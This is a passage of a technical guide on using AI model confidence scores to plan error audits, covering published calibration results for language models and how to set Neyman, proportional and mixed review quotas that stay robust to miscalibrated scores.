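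*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) separates calibration from ranking. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for scores that carry no information and 1 for a perfect ranking. A model that inflates all its scores by the same amount keeps the same AUROC. A good AUROC therefore suggests that the scores can sort cases into useful bands, but it does not measure whether they can set quotas.

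In the worked example, the four bands alone give an AUROC of 0.83, counting ties within a band as half. After the swap, the AUROC falls to 0.70.

In the extreme case, the scores carry no information and every band has a 2.6% error rate. The Neyman quotas from the worked example would then give 34% more variance than a random draw that ignores the scores, while proportional quotas would not increase the variance. With the shuffled scores in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, the average error of the proportional audit was within 0.2% of that of an audit without score bands.

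### How well calibrated current models are

Most published figures on current models are about stated confidence, where researchers ask the model how likely it is to be right. Choi and colleagues found that all eight models were overconfident on their exam with images.

They also report the expected calibration error, which is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across score bands, weighted by band size. For Claude Sonnet 5 it was 0.108, slightly more than the overall gap of 0.101 between its average confidence and its accuracy. The two would be equal if every band were overconfident, so almost all of this model's miscalibration ran in one direction. On the text-only exam, Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated of the models tested, while several others remained strongly overconfident.

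Stated confidence can be much too high and still put cases in a useful order. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. It then stated a probability of success for each and tried to resolve them. After the researchers removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained, with an average stated probability of 61.7% and a success rate of 10.3%. The stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714 for predicting success. Problems with a stated probability of at least 75% had a success rate of 23.5%, compared with 7.1% for the rest.

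The model chose its own problems, which probably made the overconfidence worse, because selecting the problems with the highest forecasts also selects those whose forecasts happen to be too high. An acceptance cutoff and the boundary of the top band have a similar effect. So even if the scores are right on average over all cases, noise in them is enough to make the top band less accurate than its scores imply.

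Not every model is overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-choice questions about spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. It graded the models' stated probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and a model that guesses at random and always states 25% scores 0.1875.

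| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human tester with internet access | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning effort) | 0.117 |
| Random guessing with 25% stated | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. In an audit, this would make the error rates guessed from its scores too high, which would do relatively little harm. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, behind older models from the same company, so a newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated. Nearly all of its stated probabilities were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, which would leave some score bands almost empty. ffrench-Constant and colleagues chose the questions to provoke particular mistakes, so the errors may not be the same size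 on routine decisions.

The direction of the error also depends on the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard tasks, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia.

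Researchers varied difficulty without changing the task by asking models to predict a person's age at death to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. On the hardest version, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%. Psychologists have described the same overconfidence on hard tasks in people since the 1970s. One explanation is that accuracy falls more than confidence as tasks get harder.

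An organisation that repeats an audit can't assume that scores it found last year to be accurate, or even too low, still are. If the system now receives harder cases, its error rate may rise while its scores barely change.

Several of the 11 models gave only round numbers in the age task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 18% of the time. Rounding creates tied scores, which a score boundary can't separate.

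Organisations can rarely look up how well a model's scores match outcomes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures. They describe the check as an illustration, not a complete survey.

They also warn that different kinds of confidence aren't interchangeable. A model's probabilities for the words it generates can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse. An organisation that switches from one to the other therefore has to check the calibration of the new scores, even if the model is the same.

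### How band results expose the fault

An audit also tests the scores. The reviews in each band are a random sample of that band, so the organisation can compare the number of errors reviewers find with the number the scores imply, which is n_h(1 − s̄) for n_h reviews with an average score of s̄.

Khaitan and colleagues made this kind of comparison with successes instead of errors. The expected number of successes in each row is the number of problems times their average stated probability.

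| Stated probability | Problems | Expected successes | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.59 | 42 | 22.1 | 2 |
| 0.60 to 0.69 | 19 | 11.8 | 1 |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 17 | 12.3 | 3 |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 8 | 6.6 | 3 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| All | 87 | 53.7 | 9 |

If the stated probabilities were right and the outcomes independent, the chance of nine or fewer successes would be about 1 in 10²⁴. Some of the problems had similar proofs, so the outcomes weren't fully independent, but that can't plausibly explain such a large gap.

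The same results show that overconfidence can also make the guessed standard deviation too high. In the lowest band, the average stated probability of 0.525 implies a standard deviation of 0.50, while the actual success rate of 2 in 42 gives 0.21. When a model is usually wrong, an overconfident score can be closer to 50% than the true success rate is, so the band looks more variable than it is. Automatically accepted decisions are mostly right, so this is unlikely to happen in an audit's bands.

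In the worked example, the scores imply an error rate of 0.5% in band A, or an expected 1.7 errors in 340 reviews. If that rate is correct, reviewers find six or more errors in fewer than 1% of audits. If the true rate is 3%, they find six or more in 94% of audits.

A smaller miscalibration is harder to detect. If band A has a 1% error rate, only about 13% of audits find six or more errors. But a miscalibration of that size raises the variance of the overall estimate by only 3%, so missing it does little harm to the audit.

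Neyman allocation gives a band fewer reviews when its scores are more overconfident, which makes the overconfidence harder to detect. If the guessed error rate for band A is 0.01%, the band gets 68 reviews. If the true rate is 3%, finding a single error is strong evidence against the scores, because they imply less than a 1% chance of finding any. But in 13% of audits the reviewers find none. Band A then seems to have no errors and to add no variance, and the estimate is too low by an average of 1.8 points, with nothing in the results to show it.

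The error rates implied by the scores have to be compared with the true rates band by band, because errors in the scores can cancel. If the scores in the original worked example are spread evenly within each band, they imply an overall error rate of 2.55%, close to the true 2.6%. Yet the implied rate is too high for band B (3% instead of 2%) and too low for band D (15% instead of 20%).

Adding up the absolute gaps avoids the cancelling, but sampling noise also produces gaps. The true expected calibration error in this example is 0.55 points. With Neyman quotas and 1,000 reviews, perfectly calibrated scores would have an apparent error of about 0.6 points from noise alone. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this kind of bias and sensitivity to where the bands lie among the measure's known limitations.

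Band results also can't show that the scores are miscalibrated for one group of cases within a band. Suppose 1,000 of band A's cases are documents of an unusual type and 20% of them are wrong, while the other 59,000 cases contain only 100 errors. The band still has 300 errors in 60,000 cases, as the scores imply. The estimate of the overall error rate is as good as before, but on average only about six of the 340 reviews fall on the unusual documents, too few for reviewers to notice that most of the band's errors are there.

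## How can an audit plan be protected against wrong scores?

Wrong scores do the most harm when they make a large band look safe and so reduce its quota of reviews. An organisation can limit the harm by setting quotas more nearly in proportion to band size than the scores suggest, by checking the scores against reviews, or by doing both. Most safeguards make the audit's estimate somewhat less precise if the scores were right.

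### Mixing Neyman and proportional quotas

The simplest safeguard is a weighted average of two plans:

n_h = k × (proportional quota) + (1 − k) × (Neyman quota from the guesses).

With k = 1/2, the quotas in the worked example are 470, 265, 159 and 106. If the guessed error rates are right, this plan has 9% more variance than Neyman allocation and 28% less than proportional allocation. If 3% of band A's decisions are wrong instead of the guessed 0.5%, the plan has 6% less variance than proportional allocation, while the pure Neyman quotas have 9% more than proportional allocation.

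Mixing also puts a ceiling on the damage, however wrong the scores are.

1. Every band gets at least k times its proportional quota.
2. Band h adds W_h²S_h²/n_h to the variance, which is therefore at most 1/k times what it would add under proportional allocation.
3. Adding up the bands, the total variance is at most 1/k times the proportional variance.

A plan that assigns half the reviews by proportional allocation and half by Neyman allocation has at most twice the variance of proportional allocation. Pure Neyman allocation based on guessed error rates has no such limit. The table gives the variance of different mixes relative to proportional allocation. In the last two columns, 3% of band A's decisions are wrong, but the scores imply 0.5% or 0.01%.

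| Share of proportional quotas (k) | Scores right | Scores imply 0.5% in A, truth 3% | Scores imply 0.01% in A, truth 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure Neyman) | 0.67 | 1.09 | 4.27 |
| 1/4 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.61 |
| 1/2 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| 3/4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 1 (proportional) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Moving a quarter of the way from Neyman allocation to proportional quotas removes most of the damage in the last column, and raises the variance by 2% if the scores are right. Moving the last quarter of the way adds 23%.

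In *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, Rebecq and Merly-Alpa (2018) base a method for choosing k on this flatness near the Neyman quotas. They asked whether another value would do better than k = 1/2, which INSEE, the French statistical office, commonly uses in its business surveys. They planned a sample of 1,000 from 102,172 French industrial firms in 88 strata, with Neyman quotas designed to estimate total turnover.

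For estimates of turnover, the standard error was 16% higher under the half-and-half plan than under Neyman allocation, and two and a half times as large under proportional allocation. For the number of firms in the Paris region, which has little to do with turnover, the standard error was 67% higher under the Neyman quotas than under proportional allocation, but only 15% higher under the half-and-half plan.

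The method plots the variance against the weight k given to the Neyman quotas and picks the point where the curve flattens out, which was k = 0.64. At that weight, the standard error for turnover was 28% higher than under Neyman allocation, and the standard error for the Paris region was 8% higher than under proportional allocation.

Rebecq and Merly-Alpa computed the quotas and the variance from the same turnover figures, so the turnover results show how much mixing increases the variance when the guesses are right. The Paris results are closer to an audit whose scores carry no information about errors. Neither covers scores that are wrong in one large band, the problem an auditor has most reason to fear.

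### Adding a constant to every guess

Another safeguard is to add the same constant c to every guessed standard deviation S̃_h before computing the quotas. This looks like a different method, but it is a mixture too. With S̄ = Σ W_h S̃_h as before, the quotas are

n_h = n W_h (S̃_h + c)/(S̄ + c),

which is the mixed plan with k = c/(S̄ + c). A constant equal to S̄, or 0.12 in the worked example, gives the half-and-half plan. When overconfident scores make every band look safe, S̄ falls and k rises, so a fixed constant moves the plan toward proportional quotas as the scores become more confident.

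Liu and colleagues tried five constants in their rule for guessing quotas from a smaller model. The guessed standard deviations can't exceed 0.5, which gives a lower bound on k for each constant. The errors are averaged over five budgets and given as a percentage of the error of a random draw without bands.

| Constant | Share of proportional quotas (k) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at least 50% | 84.0 |
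| 0.75 | at least 60% | 83.7 |
| 1 | at least 67% | 83.9 |
| 2 | at least 80% | 86.2 |
| 5 | at least 91% | 87.6 |
| Proportional quotas | 100% | 91.4 |

Constants from 0.5 to 1 did about equally well, and larger ones did worse. Liu and colleagues explain that a small constant leaves the quotas sensitive to noise in the guesses, while a large one pushes them closer to proportional. But they did not test a constant below 0.5, or none at all, so the sweep can't show how much protection the constant gives. At a constant of 5, the quotas are almost proportional, yet the error is nearly four points lower than for proportional quotas. Simulation noise probably accounts for part of that difference.

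A constant of 0.75 is too large for an audit of rare errors. Liu and colleagues' guessed standard deviations can be as high as 0.5, while those in the worked example average only 0.12. In that example, a constant of 0.75 gives k = 0.86 and quotas of 563, 254, 117 and 66, with 32% more variance than Neyman allocation. A constant of 0.1 gives 7% more variance than Neyman allocation, and it still gives 6% less than proportional allocation if 3% of band A is wrong.

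The constant can also go under the square root. Choi and colleagues show that minimising any sum of the form Σ a_h/n_h gives quotas proportional to √a_h. An organisation that cares about both the variance and Hoeffding's guarantee can therefore minimise Σ W_h²S̃_h²/n_h plus c² times Σ W_h²/n_h, and the quotas are then proportional to

W_h √(S̃_h² + c²).

With c = 0.1, the quotas are 442, 259, 174 and 124. This plan has 5% more variance than Neyman allocation if the scores are right, and 5% less variance than proportional allocation if band A is 3% wrong. When the scores are right, it adds slightly less variance than adding 0.1 outside the root would, because it hardly changes the bands that already look variable.

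### Minimum quotas

A minimum quota changes the plan only when a guess falls very low. If every band must get at least half its proportional quota, the minimums in the example are 300, 125, 50 and 25 reviews. The Neyman quotas of 340, 281, 218 and 161 already meet these minimums, so the rule doesn't change the plan if the scores are right. The rule has the same ceiling as the half-and-half mixture, because step 1 of the argument for the mixture relies only on these minimums.

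The minimum helps less when the scores are moderately wrong than when they are far off. If the scores imply an error rate of 0.5% in band A and the true rate is 3%, the minimum doesn't change the quotas, and the variance remains 9% above that of proportional allocation. If the scores imply 0.01% instead, the minimum raises band A's quota from 68 to 300, and the variance falls from 4.27 to 1.18 times that of proportional allocation. If every case in band A scores exactly 1, the minimum also keeps the estimate unbiased, because the band still gets reviews.

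Setting the same minimum number of reviews for every band gives poor protection, because large bands need more reviews. If the minimum is 100 and the scores imply an error rate of 0.01% in band A, the band gets 100 reviews and the variance is still three times that of proportional allocation. But 100 reviews are enough to show that the scores are wrong. If the error rate is p, reviewers need about 3/p reviews to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The exact numbers are 99 reviews for a rate of 3%, 299 for 1% and 598 for 0.5%.

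All the plans in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* gave each band at least two labels. This minimum did not help the reranking system whose error rose by 71.7%, because its top band already had five. A minimum of half the proportional quota would have given that band 13 labels. It would then have added about 2.2 times as much variance as under proportional quotas, instead of more than six times as much.

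Software may not set a minimum number of reviews for each group. glide-py's documentation describes a cap that keeps each group's quota within the group's size, but no minimum. The package's default Neyman rule also uses only the spread of the automatic labels within each group. If an auditor enters confidence scores as those labels, a band where every case scores 0.90 has no spread and gets no reviews, although 10% of its decisions may be wrong.

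### Learning from a pilot, then shrinking

A pilot can correct the scores with real outcomes, but a small one adds its own errors. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* used 50 pilot labels, five in each of ten bands, in its pilot experiment with 19 question-answering systems. If the estimated residual standard deviation in any band was exactly zero, the pilot-based rule returned to proportional quotas for all ten bands.

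The researchers then shrank the learned quotas by averaging them with a plan that ignores the pilot's results. The table compares four ways of setting the later quotas, all using pooled estimates. Error is relative to the score-based quotas.

| Later quotas | Systems with less error | Median error | Actual coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | (reference) | 1.00 | 94% to 95% |
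| Learned from the pilot | 0 of 19 | 1.10 | 75% to 91% |
| Half learned, half proportional | 8 of 19 | 1.02 | 92% to 94% |
| Half learned, half score-based | 17 of 19 | 0.93 | 88% to 94% |

The learned quotas did worst where the scores were most wrong. For the two systems that reranked their answers, the learned quotas gave 1.86 and 1.97 times the error of proportional allocation, compared with 1.25 and 1.15 times for score-based quotas. The unbiased composite estimate did even worse, at 2.4 and 2.6 times, so pooling bias can't explain the result.

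Five labels are probably too few to correct a band like that. In the top band where 23% of the answers were bad, all five pilot answers would be good in about a quarter of audits. Because the scores were close to 1, the residuals would then be close to zero, but not exactly zero. The rule would therefore cut the band's quota, even though its scores were wrong, instead of going back to proportional quotas.

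On the preference data, learned quotas raised the error by 4% to 60% compared with proportional allocation in seven settings and left it unchanged in the eighth. Averaging learned quotas with score-based quotas did better than score-based quotas alone in only one of the eight settings.

Coverage falls short partly because the variance estimates are usually too low. With the composite estimate, the median variance estimate was only 55% to 75% of the true variance. Using the true variance, which no auditor knows, raised coverage to between 94% and 95%. With pooling, using the true variance still left coverage as low as 87% for some systems, and coverage reached 95% only after the researchers also subtracted the bias.

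An organisation that must report an interval should therefore be more cautious about the averaged quotas than one that needs only the estimate. The paper suggests merging thin bands or giving them more labels, then checking the coverage again.

Shrinking does help in the worked example. The typical pilot of ten reviews per band, with the half-error repair, leaves 960 of the 1,000 reviews. For this pilot, the table gives the variance relative to the best quotas for 1,000 reviews, using Choi and colleagues' estimator, which gives the pilot almost no weight.

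| Quotas for the later reviews | Error rates as in the example | Band A 3% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based (314, 317, 196, 133) | 1.05 | 1.29 |
| From the pilot (517, 215, 142, 86) | 1.23 | 1.05 |
| Average of the two | 1.09 | 1.11 |

The average is never the best plan, but it avoids the worst result of either. The pilot's good result in the last column is partly luck. The pilot found no errors in band A, and the band's high quota comes from the half-error repair, which amounts to a deliberate overestimate.

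An organisation that gets each result before choosing the next case can keep updating its plan instead. In the method of Morikawa and colleagues, the imaginary reviews in the variance formula serve the same purpose as the constant, and they count for less as real reviews come in. They report that their results held up when they varied those starting assumptions.

### Protecting individual chances of review

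Wrong scores are more dangerous when every case has its own chance of review, because each reviewed case is then weighted by one divided by that chance. Under the square-root rule in the calibrated version of the worked example, a decision scored 0.9999 has about a 0.08% chance of review and counts for roughly 1,260 cases. If a reviewer picks such a decision and finds it wrong, the estimated error rate rises by 1.26 percentage points, almost half the true rate of 2.6%.

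Mixing also protects an audit plan against wrong scores. If each case's chance of review is the average of its chance under the square-root rule and an equal chance of 1%, no chance falls below 0.5%. Each reviewed case then represents at most 200 cases, and the same discovery moves the estimate by at most 0.2 points.

Li, Zrnic and Candès designed RobustASI (2026) for uncertainty estimates that may be inaccurate. It extends active statistical inference by first labelling a pilot sample and using the results to adjust the sampling rule.

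In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, RobustASI beat its own equal-chance control for 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, which shows that selecting uncertain cases helped within the procedure. But the control did not sort the cases into score bands, so those wins don't show that the procedure is a good way to use the scores. RobustASI beat proportional quotas in such bands for only four systems.

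RobustASI fixes only the expected number of labels, so the researchers checked whether variation in the actual number had distorted the comparison. For each run, they computed the error of a proportional plan with the same number of labels as RobustASI had used. RobustASI still had a lower error than the proportional plan for only four systems. On the preference data, its advantage over the control came mostly from one dataset, HelpSteer3.

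An auditor with a fixed budget would have to stop RobustASI when the budget runs out. Stopping there changes the chances of selection, so the estimate would need retesting under that rule. For an audit that needs one overall rate, proportional bands are simpler and, on this evidence, usually more precise.

### Recalibrating the scores on earlier audits

An organisation with past audits can also recalibrate the scores, which mixtures and minimums leave unchanged. Recalibration replaces the error rate that a score implies with the rate reviewers found at that score. The organisation then sets the quotas from the corrected rates, and the estimate stays unbiased as long as the correction uses only earlier outcomes.

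One way is to recalibrate each band, replacing the rate its scores imply with the rate found in last year's audit. Suppose the true rate in band A was 3% last year and is still 3%, while the scores imply 0.5%. If last year's audit included 340 reviews in band A, its estimate for that band would fall between about 1.2% and 4.8% in 95% of audits. Quotas based on any estimate in that range would give a result with at most 5% more variance than the best quotas, provided the guesses for the other bands are right, compared with 21% more without recalibration.

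The other common way is to adjust all the scores with a single number, called a temperature (T). This method divides the logarithm of each score's odds by T, so a T above 1 moves the scores toward 0.5. Lowering band A's average score from 0.995 to 0.97 takes a T of about 1.52. The same T raises the implied error rates to 9% in band B, 16% in C and 24% in D, above the true rates of 2%, 8% and 20%.

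Even this crude correction reduces the excess variance of score-based quotas, relative to the best quotas, from 24% to 8%. The temperature is right for band A, which matters most, and the guesses that are too high in the other bands do limited harm. However, the method corrects overconfidence in every band or in none, so if only one band is wrong, the band-by-band correction is better, provided there are enough reviews.

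There is little direct evidence that recalibration improves quotas. The closest test is the softening experiment in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, but it used a temperature of T = 2 everywhere instead of fitting one to earlier labels. A fitted temperature might do better, or might do worse with few labels.

Recalibrating the scores inside the estimate adds little once the audit uses bands. With ten bands per group on the preference data, the effect of the three methods the paper tested ranged from a 0.8% reduction in mean squared error to a 3.3% increase. In such an audit, recalibration should therefore help by improving the quotas and the band boundaries.

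Recalibration can also correct band boundaries that distorted scores have shifted, as long as the distortion kept the cases in the same order. If a new model version sharpens all the scores, the fitted curve shows which new score corresponds to the old 0.99, and the boundary can move there.

Some faults remain whatever curve the organisation fits:

- A curve gives the same error rate to every case with the same score, so it can't separate good decisions from bad ones that share a score, as in the earlier example of cases swapped between bands A and D.
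- A correction from last year's audit is wrong if the model, the cases or the kind of score has changed since.
- Rare errors leave little to fit. If reviewers found two errors in 340 cases from band A, the true rate could be anywhere up to about 2%.
- Reviews of cases below the cutoff don't reveal how often the accepted decisions are wrong, because the curve may bend between the two.

### An order of steps without past audits

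*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* recommends that a team with scores and no relevant labels use proportional quotas in score bands, with no pilot. That advice comes from data where errors were common and unequal quotas usually helped little. When errors are rare, Neyman allocation can help much more, cutting variance by up to a third in the worked example. A half-and-half mixture of Neyman and proportional allocation keeps most of that gain, with a known limit on the loss. An organisation that can't accept any risk of doing worse than proportional allocation should still use it.

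1. Sort the cases by score and draw the bands. The paper's experiments support five to ten bands, or fewer with a small budget. Tied top scores go in a band of their own.
2. Compute score-based quotas, and treat any implied error rate below 0.5% as 0.5%.
3. Average them with the proportional quotas. In the worked example this gives 464, 290, 152 and 94. The variance is 26% below that of proportional allocation if the error rates are as in the example, and 5% below it if band A is 3% wrong.
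4. Write down the bands, weights and quotas before anyone reviews a case, then draw the cases at random within each band.
5. Finish every quota, compute the stratified estimate and compare the errors found in each band with the number the scores implied.
6. If a band shows no errors, report an upper limit for it, because its estimated variance is zero and the usual interval will be too narrow. No errors in 464 reviews of band A would still be compatible with a rate of about 0.6%.

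A separate pilot isn't worth running here, because the first audit supplies more reviews per band than a pilot would, and the organisation can use those reviews to plan the second audit.

### An order of steps with past audits

1. Check that the old audits still apply. If the organisation has replaced the model, changed the kind of score or started sending it different cases, the steps for an auditor without past audits are safer.
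2. Add up the past reviews in each band and compute the error rates, which recalibrates the scores band by band.
3. In bands with few errors, use a high estimate. After two errors in 340 reviews of band A, a guess of 2% gives the band 506 reviews. That costs 11% more variance if the true rate is still 0.5%, and comes within 1% of the best plan if the rate has risen to 3%.
4. Put the past rates into the variance formula for a few candidate plans, such as proportional, Neyman and one or two mixtures. Repeat the calculation with the top band several times worse than before, and drop any plan that then does much worse than proportional allocation.
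5. If the remaining plans differ by only a few per cent, take the simplest. The paper gives the same advice, and adds that the data used to choose a method should be separate from the data used to judge it.
6. Keep a quarter of the proportional quotas in the mixture and a minimum of half the proportional quota in every band. If the past rates still hold, this costs about 2% in the worked example.
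7. Fix the plan, carry out the audit and compare each band's errors with the past rate. If reviewers find six or more errors in 340 cases from band A, where the past rate predicts 1.7, the next plan should give proportional quotas a larger share until the organisation knows why.
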